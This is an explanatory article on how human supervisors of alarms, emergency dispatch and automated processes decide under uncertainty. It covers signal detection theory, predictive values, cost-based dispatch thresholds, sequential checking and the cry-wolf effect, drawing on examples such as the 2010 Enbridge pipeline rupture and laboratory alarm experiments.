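# How people decide under uncertainty when supervising alarms, dispatch and automated decisions

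## What does a person supervising a stream of events have to decide?

Supervisory control is work in which a person monitors a largely automatic process and intervenes when something needs a decision. Control-room operators do it for pipelines and refineries, alarm-centre operators for burglar and fire alarms, and remote supervisors for vehicles that mostly drive themselves. Ambulance dispatchers do similar work, though their reports come more from callers than from sensors. All of these people sit far from the events they supervise, watch a stream of uncertain reports, and decide for each one whether to act, check first or do nothing.

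The idea of supervisory control came out of space engineering. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how a person on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers the arm directly sees every mistake too late. Engineers could get round the delay by sending the remote machine a goal and letting a computer there control the movements. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later extended the idea to any process with a computer between the person and the work. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined supervisory control as a situation in which a person makes sense of events with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which a computer then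 pursues automatically. He lists the supervisor's jobs as planning, giving the machine commands, watching it, noticing when it fails or finishes, stepping in during emergencies and learning from experience. His similar list in *Automation* includes diagnosing problems as a separate job.

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) compares supervising an automatic system to managing a subordinate. The comparison works well for giving orders but less well for the time between orders, because a manager whose subordinate works faultlessly can do something else, while the supervisor of an automatic plant has to stay and watch.

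*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation changes an operator's job. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including every situation they did not foresee. This makes the job "very boring but very responsible". Citing vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail, and that person has the same difficulty staying attentive. The control system can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. The operator who then takes over has had little recent practice and needs time to work out what state the plant is in.

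Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper and argued from other people's studies and plants she knew of, but her central point has lasted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution. It adds that variability in human performance, which the field tends to treat as a defect, is an asset that most of the field's remedies depend on. The evidence that automation makes work duller is weaker. *Boredom in the Workplace* (2016), a review of boredom research, treats this only as a possibility. A busy ambulance centre can have the opposite problem.

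### One call and one alarm

In an invented but ordinary ambulance call, a woman rings at night because her father has chest pain and feels sick. The dispatcher asks whether he is awake, how he is breathing and how old he is, and forms a first judgement within a minute or so. She can dispatch, which means committing a costly response, here an ambulance and its crew. She can check, which means gathering more evidence before deciding, either by asking more questions or by having a nurse ring back. Or she can send nothing and suggest a doctor's appointment. If a crew goes, it will report what it found, though she may never learn the hospital's diagnosis. If no crew goes, she may hear nothing more, and then she can't tell whether the father slept it off or his daughter drove him to hospital.

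Staff in an industrial control room first learn of an event through instruments. On the evening of 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. Staff at its owner, Enbridge, were finishing a planned shutdown of the line from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. When alarms went off, they attributed them to "column separation", which the broadcaster Michigan Public (2012) explains as an air bubble in the line. More pumping pressure clears a bubble, so the staff restarted the pipeline twice, for an hour the first time and for at least 45 minutes the second.

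According to *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), those two restarts accounted for 81 percent of the oil that escaped, and more than 17 hours passed before anyone at the company discovered the rupture. At 9:25 that evening, residents had begun ringing the local 911 centre about a smell, but the feedback came only when someone rang Enbridge at 11:17 the next morning.

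The National Energy Board, the Canadian regulator, found that Enbridge also failed to follow approved procedures, so the first judgement was not solely to blame. That judgement was not foolish, because the same line had had three column separations in the previous twelve months, the latest about a month before the rupture, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*.

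Both stories roughly follow the sequence in *Alarm information in fault diagnosis* (Stanton, 1991), which draws on interviews, questionnaires and observation of how operators handle alarms. Operators observe, accept, analyse, investigate (the check), correct and monitor. In Edmonton, the staff decided the cause was a bubble and made a correction that suited a bubble but made a burst pipe worse. They then read further alarms as a bubble too. Stanton also found that the stages need different information and that some of these needs may conflict, so a display that helps operators notice an alarm can be poor for working out its cause.

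Some alarms can't be checked against other information, so the person can only comply with them or ignore them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) gives the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in a cockpit. When other data are available, Manzey and colleagues expect people to decide in two steps. If the alarm seems trustworthy enough, they respond at once, and if it seems worthless enough, they ignore it at once. In the wide range between these extremes, they look at other data before deciding, which takes time.

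### Whether it is real, how serious it is, and what may come next

The staff in Edmonton were unsure whether there was a leak. Most laboratory research on alarms deals with this uncertainty about whether an event is real, because an experimenter can decide the answer in advance.

The dispatcher with the chest-pain call has a different difficulty, because she is almost sure that the man is ill but does not know how ill. Giving an event a lower priority than it needed is under-triage, and giving it a higher one is over-triage. How serious an event is also depends on the circumstances. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, illustrate this with air traffic control, where a conflict formally exists once two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller may treat two aircraft 8 miles apart as urgent if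 many others around them are climbing and descending, yet be unconcerned about two that pass 6 miles apart in level cruise. They conclude that a real-world signal is often a matter of degree, and they propose scoring each event between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no.

The supervisor also has to weigh each event against the rest of the queue. An ambulance on its way to a patient with chest pain cannot go to the cardiac arrest reported four minutes later, and checking one alarm takes time away from the others. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to *Alarming discoveries* in the trade publication Process Online. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate any of them. In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton (1994) complained that industrial alarm systems emphasize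 detecting a single event at the expense of what the alarm means for the task as a whole.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

To measure performance, researchers usually set seriousness and the queue aside. They treat each event as either real or harmless, and each final response as either yes or no. A check postpones the yes or no and does not add a third answer. Four outcomes are possible:

- A hit: the event is real and the person or detector flags it.
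- A miss: the event is real and nobody flags it.
- A false alarm: the event is harmless and the person or detector flags it.
- A correct rejection: the event is harmless and nobody flags it.

The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real events that a detector or person flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that get flagged, which equals one minus what doctors call specificity. Parasuraman and colleagues note that these two rates describe the performance completely, because the remaining real events are misses and the remaining harmless events are correct rejections.

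Signal detection theory explains where the two rates come from. Engineers developed it for radar and sonar, and by the 1960s psychologists were applying it to people detecting faint sounds or lights (Sheridan gives a brief history). It applies equally well to a machine, a person, or the two together.

The strength of evidence for an event can be plotted along a horizontal line, from weak on the left to strong on the right. Harmless events form a bell-shaped hill towards the left, and real events form a second hill further to the right. The hills overlap where bubbles and leaks look alike. A vertical line drawn somewhere through the plot marks the threshold, also called the criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed for a detector or person to treat an event as real. Everything to the right of the threshold is flagged. The hit rate is the share of the real-event hill that lies beyond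 the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless-event hill that lies beyond it.

Discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"), measures how well a detector or person separates real events from harmless ones. It is the distance between the two peaks, divided by the standard deviation the hills share. If the hills are normal curves of equal width, a detector with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 has a d′ of about 2.9, which is respectable. Moving the threshold does not change d′ but trades one error for the other. If this detector's threshold moves right until it flags only 1 in 100 harmless events, its hit rate falls to about 0.73. To catch 99 in 100 real events, it would have to flag about 27 in 100 harmless ones. Only better evidence, such as a better sensor or a more informative question to the caller, increases d′. The best threshold depends on how serious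 each kind of error is.

### The same detector at two base rates

A person who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent or "all clear" outputs that are correct, or correct rejections divided by the sum of correct rejections and misses. Both depend on the detector and on the base rate, the share of all incoming events that are real.

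Suppose 10,000 events arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are real. The detector above catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless events, which makes 495 false alarms. So 90 of the 585 alarms are real, and the PPV is about 15%. If half the events were real, the same detector's PPV would be about 95%.

| Out of 10,000 events | 1% are real | 50% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 4,500 |
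| Misses | 10 | 500 |
| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| PPV | 15.4% | 94.7% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 90.5% |

The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a real event as a harmless one (0.90 divided by 0.05), so an alarm is strong evidence and multiplies the odds that the event is real by 18. But if only 1% of events are real, the odds start at 1 to 99 and an alarm raises them to 18 to 99, or 2 real alarms for every 11 false ones. If half the events are real, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 18 to 1.

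A low PPV therefore doesn't prove that a detector is bad. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told Inside Climate News that leak alarms are false 99 times out of 100. This is one person's estimate from an interview, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but a detector as good as the one in the example would produce it if about one event in 1,800 were a real leak. A stricter threshold that lowered the false alarm rate to 0.01 would raise the PPV in the 1% stream from 15% to about 42%, but the detector would miss 27 real events instead of 10.

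The NPV of 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who ignored the detector and called every event harmless would be right 99% of the time in the same stream. The detector's silence lowers the chance of a real event from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, which is still well worth having. PPV and NPV also move in opposite directions as the base rate changes. When Manzey and colleagues varied only the base rate to produce alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 for their experiments, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

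The PPV and NPV correspond to two kinds of dependence on an alarm. Compliance is responding as the alarm suggests when it sounds, and reliance is refraining from action or checking while it is silent. A sensible person would comply more when the PPV is higher and rely more on the alarm's silence when the NPV is higher. How people actually respond at different PPVs has to be tested by experiment.

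Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can form a roughly accurate picture of PPV and NPV from experience, but not of the underlying hit rate and false alarm rate. This assumption may be too optimistic for the NPV where feedback is poor. A supervisor in the 1% stream who responds to every alarm learns the truth about 585 events. She learns nothing about the other 9,415 unless somebody telephones, and until then she can't tell the 10 misses from the 9,405 correct rejections.

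## When is it best to dispatch, to check first, or to do nothing?

If a supervisor knew how likely an event was to be real and how bad each mistake would be, she could calculate the best response with simple algebra. Nobody in a control room does this calculation for every alarm, but researchers need it as a standard for judging whether a dispatcher who checks every call is careful or wasteful.

In what follows, p is the probability that an event is real, given what the supervisor knows so far. It equals the base rate before any alarm and the PPV after one. M is the loss from a miss, F the loss from a needless dispatch and c the loss from a check. M and F measure how much worse each mistake is than the right response, so M covers only the harm that a crew would have prevented, and sending a crew to a real event counts as zero loss.

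The check has a hit rate s and a specificity t, meaning that it confirms a share s of real events and clears a share t of harmless ones. The supervisor then does as the check suggests. Her three options have these average costs:

- Doing nothing: pM
- Dispatching: (1 − p)F
- Checking: c + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − t)F

Each check costs c. If the event is real, there is a 1 − s chance that the check wrongly clears it and the event is missed. If the event is harmless, there is a 1 − t chance that the check wrongly confirms it and a crew goes out unnecessarily. The best option is the one with the lowest total expected cost.

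Doctors call this the threshold approach. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between them. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both thresholds that match the costs above, and trace part of the reasoning back to 1884, when Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

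### A worked example

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted trip (M = 9, F = 1) and a check is one-fifth as bad as a wasted trip (c = 0.2). These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes.

If no check is possible, dispatching is better when 9p exceeds 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.10. At p = 0.10, crews make nine wasted trips for every real event they reach, and those nine trips together are as bad as the miss they prevent. A dispatcher whose crews find nothing on eight trips out of ten may therefore be doing her job well.

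With a perfect check, she should check when the chance that the event is real is between about 2% and 80%. Ignoring an event with a 1% chance of being real costs 0.09 on average, less than half the cost of the check. Above 80%, the check would prevent a wasted trip less than one time in five, so it costs more than it saves.

If the check has a hit rate and a specificity of 0.9, the range shrinks to about 0.04–0.39. The upper limit moves much further than the lower one because the worst error is clearing a real event, and real events are common when p is high. At p = 0.80, checking would add 0.72 in misses and save only 0.18 in wasted trips.

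*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states that a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. Even if this imperfect check were free, it would be useless above p = 0.50, because an all-clear would still leave the probability above 0.10, where she should dispatch anyway. It would also be useless below about 0.012, because even a confirmation would leave the probability too low to justify sending a crew.

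Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the check is perfect but waiting for it adds a harm of 3 to each real event. The expected loss from checking is now 0.2 + 3p, and checking is best only when p is between about 0.03 and 0.20. Waiting harms only people with real emergencies, so the expected harm is greatest when an emergency is likely. A dispatcher can sometimes avoid the delay by sending the crew and continuing to ask questions while it drives, though the crew must then be recalled if the answers are reassuring.

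| Check available | Do nothing below p = | Dispatch at once above p = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Hit rate and specificity of 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Perfect, but waiting adds a harm of 3 to real events | 0.03 | 0.20 |

A check is most valuable at p = 0.10, where doing nothing and dispatching cost the same. At that point the perfect check saves 0.9 and the imperfect one saves 0.72, before counting the cost of the check itself. The imperfect check is therefore not worth using at any p if it costs more than 0.72.

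Following the model may lead to too little checking. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that it treats a test's hit rate and specificity as fixed, although many tests give a graded result and the doctor can choose the cutoff. A nurse who rings a patient back can do the same. If the patient already seems likely to be ill, she can require stronger reassurance from the call before she cancels the ambulance. Adapting the check in this way makes it worth using over a wider range than 0.04–0.39.

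### Where to set the alarm

The same costs determine how sensitive an alarm should be. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" signal detection theory*, show how adding the value of each outcome turns signal detection theory into a model of the best decision. When correct responses cost nothing, the best threshold is:

(1 − p)/p × F/M

This number is the lowest ratio at which the detector should flag an event, where the ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event is real divided by its probability if the event is harmless. In the example, it is 0.11 when 50% of events are real, 1 when 10% are, and 11 when 1% are.

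If every alarm sends out a crew, the detector from the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, alarms too often for these costs when only 1% of events are real. At the best threshold, it would catch about 74% of real events and flag about 1.1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 events, it would miss 26 real ones instead of 10, adding 144 to the cost, but it would avoid 384 wasted trips. The total cost would fall from 585 to about 345.

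Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that designers typically set alarm thresholds low because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. This assumption is often right, but it doesn't by itself justify a low threshold. At a 1% base rate, a miss has to be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm before the best likelihood-ratio threshold falls as low as 1.

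A better defence of sensitive alarms is that an alarm can prompt the imperfect check instead of sending a crew. Checking is justified once the evidence is 3.8 times as likely if the event is real as if it is not. The supervisor should do nothing below this threshold, check above it, and dispatch without checking only if the ratio exceeds about 63. Manzey and colleagues expect people to behave in much this way when they can look at other data.

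The best response to an alarm depends on how often events are real. In the 1% stream, an alarm from the original detector is real 15% of the time, so the supervisor should check when it sounds and do nothing otherwise. If half of all events are real, the alarm is right 95% of the time, so she should dispatch at once. Even when no alarm sounds in that stream, there is a 9.5% chance of a real event, so she should still check.

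### When to stop checking

A dispatcher can check further by asking another question, and an operator can do so by looking at another gauge. Each result changes p, and the supervisor then decides again whether to dispatch, check or do nothing.

If the imperfect check confirms the alarm that is real 15% of the time, p rises to 62% and the supervisor should dispatch. If the check clears it, p falls to 2% and she should drop it. In either case, a second check isn't worthwhile at a cost of 0.2. If each check cost only 0.05 and its mistakes were independent of the others', she should run a second one whatever the first one showed. At 62%, one all-clear would only bring p back to 15%, where dispatching still beats doing nothing, but two all-clears in a row would change her decision. A supervisor who looks only one check ahead can therefore stop too early.

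Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the general method. After each observation, the observer updates a running total of how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. If the total crosses an upper or lower limit, the observer stops, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that for two simple hypotheses, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. The proof does not cover which error rates to accept, which depends on M, F and the cost of each observation.

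Psychologists study this problem under the name deferred decision making. In *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988), six volunteers played doctors who had to decide which of two equally likely diseases a patient had. They could buy any number of tests, each right 65% of the time, and they lost 25 cents for a wrong diagnosis. When every test cost a quarter of a cent, the best rule was to stop once one disease was four test results ahead, which made it about 92% likely. When the price doubled with each test, the lead needed to stop was only two after the second test and zero after the fifth.

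People do something like this even when they shouldn't. Busemeyer and Rapoport review earlier experiments in which people demanded less and less evidence as they bought more tests, although the best lead to require stayed constant. In one of those experiments, people often gave up late in a sequence with the evidence exactly balanced, so they had learned nothing from the tests they bought. In Busemeyer and Rapoport's own experiments, a short-sighted rule best described the volunteers' choices. They bought tests until the expected loss from deciding at once was no greater than the total cost of all the tests so far plus the next one. This rule counts money already spent, which should not affect the choice.

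This habit of accepting weaker evidence as time passes may do less damage in an emergency than in the laboratory. If each further minute harms a patient more than the last, the best rule is to do the same. A dispatcher who settles for weaker evidence after three minutes of questions could be impatient or right, and an observer can't tell which without knowing how much the delay harms the patient.

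In *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, Hausmann and Läge (2008) propose that people search for information until they reach a personal "desired level of confidence". If so, two operators facing the same costs may differ greatly in how much they check.

The order of checks matters too. Böttcher and Felder consider a doctor who treats only if two tests are both positive. The order doesn't affect her final conclusion, but it does affect the expected cost and harm of testing, because a negative first result makes the second test unnecessary. She should favour starting with a test that is cheap, harmless and likely to rule out the need for the second. In a control room, this usually means looking at a second gauge before sending someone to drive along the pipeline. Their calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which they admit may not be true of real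 tests. For example, a dispatcher who asks a confused caller the same question twice will probably get the same wrong answer.

Sometimes waiting is a way to check. Wickens and Colcombe point out that a pilot who delays responding to a warning about another aircraft gets more reliable information about whether the two will come close, but has less time left to turn.

### Disputed costs, unknown odds and shared crews

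The sum requires M and F in the same unit. People may reasonably refuse to put a death and a wasted trip on one scale, but any threshold they use for dispatch still implies a ratio of M to F. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about algorithms that score airline passengers for security screening. However accurate the algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold. A dispatcher who sends a crew at a 10% chance but not at 9% is acting as though a miss were about nine or ten times as bad as a wasted trip.

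Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that medical decision-makers often can't or don't want to reveal the ratio they use, or don't know it. Doctors also lack an agreed way to find the right threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. One response is to ask for the threshold directly instead of valuing each harm separately. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries this by having clinicians weigh the harms intuitively. This is easier for clinicians, but it can't show that their intuitions are right.

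Disagreement about how bad a miss is matters less when a check is available. Suppose one manager thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a wasted trip and another thinks it is 50 times as bad. Without a check, the first would dispatch at probabilities above 17% and the second at probabilities above 2%. With the imperfect check at 0.2, both would check any event with a probability between about 7% and 12%. They would still disagree about many other events, but they could identify which ones.

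Between 94% and 99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms, according to Blackstone, Buck and Hakim (2005), who estimate that 36 million false calls in the United States in 2000 cost $1.8 billion, or $50 each. On these rough figures, if nobody can check first, sending a car is worthwhile only if reaching a real burglary is worth at least about $780 when 6% of alarms are real, or about $4,950 when 1% are. Arriving after the burglar has left may not be worth that much. These estimates leave out the value of other work the officers could have done.

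The probability p is often as uncertain as the costs. Past records help, but a single street alarm box may have too few to give a reliable estimate. In *Empirical Bayes Methods Applied to Spatial Analysis Problems*, Carter and Rolph (1973) addressed this problem for fire alarm boxes in the Bronx. They grouped the boxes into similar neighbourhoods and used records from 1967–1969 to estimate the chance that an alarm from each box meant a building fire rather than a false alarm or burning rubbish. They then used the 1970 alarms to test a dispatching rule based on these estimates.

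Where no such records exist, people's dislike of unknown odds can affect the choice. Sevim and Felder (2022) show in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* that this dislike makes testing more attractive to a doctor who would otherwise not treat, and less attractive to one who would otherwise treat. Both changes are what we would expect if the doctor acted as if p were higher than her best guess, though this doesn't settle whether she should.

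The model's most serious limitation for dispatch is that it treats each event separately, although events share the same crews. Suppose only one ambulance is free, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will need it before it returns and will go without. Sending it now adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, whether or not the present call is real. The threshold for dispatching without a check then rises from 10% to 37%. Whether a call justifies immediate dispatch can therefore depend on how many ambulances are free, even when the patient is equally ill.

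Swersey's *A Markovian Decision Model for Deciding How Many Fire Companies to Dispatch* (1982) gives fire departments a rule that accounts for this competition. Under the rule, they send more companies when an alarm is more likely to be serious or more companies are free nearby, and fewer when the surrounding area produces many alarms. The model therefore allows a partial response as well as a full one or none. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes a similar approach that New York introduced in November 1972, when the busiest areas began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious.

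### Fixed rules and expert recognition

Many dispatch centres would not want their staff to estimate p. A contributor to the trade magazine Firehouse argues that dispatchers should always plan for the worst case and never assume that a fire isn't serious, and that a standard process reduces the risk of errors of judgement. This approach has several advantages. The people who write the rules can spend months studying thousands of records, whereas a dispatcher has only seconds to act on what one frightened caller says. Rules also treat callers alike, and managers can check whether staff followed them.

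But a rule that assumes the worst treats p as 1, which does little harm when crews are idle and a lot when they are scarce. The best evidence on this comes from *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies*, which compares New York's traditional policy with a rule that used the history of each location and time of day to estimate the chance of a serious fire. In a simulation of actual incidents from July 1972, both policies sent a second engine at the outset to the same share of all incidents, but the new rule raised the share of fires in occupied buildings that got one from 65% to 85%. The second engine and second ladder truck also reached serious fires 25 to 45 seconds sooner on average, with about the same total workload. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that a centre can use probabilities and still keep fixed rules, by doing the calculations beforehand.

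Researchers in naturalistic decision making, who study experts at work, have a deeper objection, which is that experienced people rarely compare options. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, called recognition-primed decision making, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, thinks of an action that suits it, imagines how that action would play out and changes it if she foresees a problem. If good decisions happen this way, a standard based on probabilities and costs may seem irrelevant.

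In *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015) asked 15 operations controllers and duty managers at a European airline to think aloud while they replanned flights around an invented winter storm, designed to be unlike anything in the past ten years. Only 17% of their statements were about weighing options, and 69% of their steps from one stage of thought to another were shortcuts based on recognition. Two experts ranked the plans, and people who did more step-by-step reasoning tended to have worse ones (a correlation of about −0.52). Richters and colleagues suggest that the better planners broke an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts.

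This is a small study at one airline, and a correlation can't show that deliberate reasoning caused the worse plans. Controllers who were already struggling may have reasoned more. Nobody could say what the right plan was, so two colleagues judged the plans' quality, and one of them had taken part in the experiment two years earlier. Replanning a day's flights is also quite different from deciding whether one alarm is real.

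The usual reply to the naturalistic view is that experts' recognition is only as good as the practice and feedback behind it. Richters and colleagues themselves note that their controllers met large disruptions only one to three times a year and got no formal feedback on their decisions. They borrow the term "fractionated expertise" from Daniel Kahneman and Klein for professionals who are expert at only some parts of their job. A dispatcher may be very good at recognising a cardiac arrest because crews report back on every one, but poor at recognising which of the callers she turned away were ill.

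The model is a standard for people's choices, whether or not they think in numbers. An expert who recognises when to check will do well by it without having heard of p. The staff in Edmonton also recognised a familiar pattern, a bubble in the line. Even if a bubble was by far the most likely explanation, a small chance of a burst pipe was enough to justify a check before they restarted the pumps, because restarting late does much less harm than pumping oil into a wetland.

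## How do people respond to alarms they cannot check?

A supervisor who can't check an alarm has to answer it or ignore it. If most of her alarms turn out to be false, she may begin to answer them late, then answer only some, and eventually none. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable and *Cry Wolf*, Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings at different positive predictive values (PPVs), the proportion of warnings that are true. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 0.39 and above, but they shifted clearly to slow ones at 0.25. People apparently tolerate many false alarms, since about three in five warnings are false at a PPV of 0.39.

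Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, counted how many alarms people answered when 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of participants showed probability matching, which means that the percentage of alarms they answered roughly matched the percentage that were real. The other 10% or so answered every alarm when 75% were real or ignored every alarm when 25% were real.

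Probability matching also occurs in experiments without alarms. Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe it as the extreme case of a human tendency to spread choices over several options even when this lowers the total reward. Schuler (2024), in the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports that researchers disagree about whether it is a mental limitation or a clever response to uncertainty. It would be clever if false alarms followed a pattern that people could learn, for example if a sensor gave false alarms mostly on windy nights, but laboratory alarms usually come in random order.

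### A simulated chemical plant

In the first of their four experiments, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant. The students had to order chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, and inspect containers of the finished product, which passed a control station at about six a minute. An alarm system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light otherwise. The student then had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass, and could not use anything else on the screen to check whether the light was right.

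The alarm system had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, giving a d′ of only about 1.1. Each student worked at one of five PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. The experimenters set the PPV by varying the share of faulty containers from about 5% to about 80%.

The students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. The experimenters then told them how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections to expect. The students next completed two blocks of 100 containers without the buzzer. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether it was a miss or a needless rework. They also gained 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals, and students with more points received more pay.

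In the second block, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of them on average, and those whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 answered nearly all of them. From 0.1 to 0.5, the averages looked like almost perfect probability matching, but they combined students who used very different strategies. The table shows how many students used each one. Manzey and colleagues give the totals, and the split between the three lowest PPVs follows from the group sizes in their statistical tests.

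| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, another 16 used a mixed strategy, and three answered nearly every alarm. At a PPV of 0.5, the seven mixed responders answered 66% of alarms on average, significantly more than the 50% that matching predicts. The group average was close to 50%, at about 47%, because it also included four students who answered almost no alarms and one who answered almost all. Mixed responders also answered more alarms than matching predicts at PPVs of 0.1 (20%) and 0.7 (84%). The only exception was a PPV of 0.3, where their average of 47% did not differ significantly from the PPV, but a test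 on five people can detect only a large difference.

Bliss and colleagues had found far fewer people who responded to every alarm or to none. The extreme positive predictive values (PPVs) of 0.1 and 0.9 explain some of the difference, because a person who responds to 90% of alarms to match a PPV of 0.9 is hard to tell from one who responds to all of them. Even at the three middle PPVs, 17 of the 34 students responded to all or none. This agrees with Bliss's later review of his own experiments, in which up to 52% of people did the same when they could not check the alarms.

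Schuler objects that the 90% cutoff may misclassify some all-or-nothing responders. Someone who answers every alarm at first and then ignores every alarm will count as mixed. Manzey and colleagues reduced this problem by classifying only the second block, but some students may still have been changing their minds. The differences between the groups grew from the first block to the second, so a longer experiment might have found more all-or-nothing responding.

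### Why all or nothing gives the most correct decisions

Suppose the PPV is p and a person answers a share q of alarms, with no way of telling real ones from false ones. She is right about the real alarms she answers and the false alarms she ignores. Her share of correct decisions is therefore:

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If p is below 0.5, the last term is negative, so each alarm she answers lowers her expected score and she should answer none. If p is above 0.5, she should answer all of them. At a PPV of 0.3, she would be right 70% of the time if she ignored every alarm, but only 58% of the time if she answered a random 30% of them. The five mixed responders in the 0.3 group answered 47% of alarms and could expect to be right about 51% of the time.

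At a PPV of exactly 0.5, a student can expect to be right half the time whatever she does. Manzey and colleagues call the mixed strategy irrational, but the seven students who used it at this PPV should have lost no points on the alarms. At most, they lost time they could have spent ordering chemicals. Students with PPVs of 0.5 or less placed more orders than those with higher PPVs, which suggests that ignoring alarms freed some time.

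Manzey and colleagues suspect that the mixed responders were reluctant to ignore alarms and answered some as a compromise. This is plausible, since most alarms outside the laboratory signal something more serious than a faulty container.

If a miss is worse than a false alarm, it is still best to answer either every alarm or none, but a person should start answering at a lower PPV. If a miss is nine times as bad, as in the earlier example, she should answer every alarm once the PPV exceeds 0.10. Suppose 100 alarms have a PPV of 0.3, and each false alarm she answers counts as 1 point of harm and each miss as 9. Ignoring all of them gives 30 × 9 = 270 points, answering all of them gives 70, and matching gives about 210. Ignoring these alarms, which was the best strategy in the experiment, is now the worst of the three. Manzey and colleagues make the same point when they call the cry-wolf effect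 a rational choice under their conditions, "albeit not with respect to safety".

The researchers draw two practical conclusions for alarms that nobody can check. If more than half of the alarms are genuine (a PPV above 0.5), the designers might as well automate the response, because people will answer nearly every alarm anyway. If the PPV is lower and misses are much worse than false alarms, managers should order staff to respond to every alarm, as airlines usually do with the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Such an order takes the decision away from the person in the control room, but someone still has to work out whether avoiding misses is worth the wasted responses. The first conclusion assumes that the operator has no information beyond what the alarm system uses. The experiment was designed that way, but a dispatcher who has spoken to the caller has evidence of her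 own.

### What false alarms do to the quiet periods

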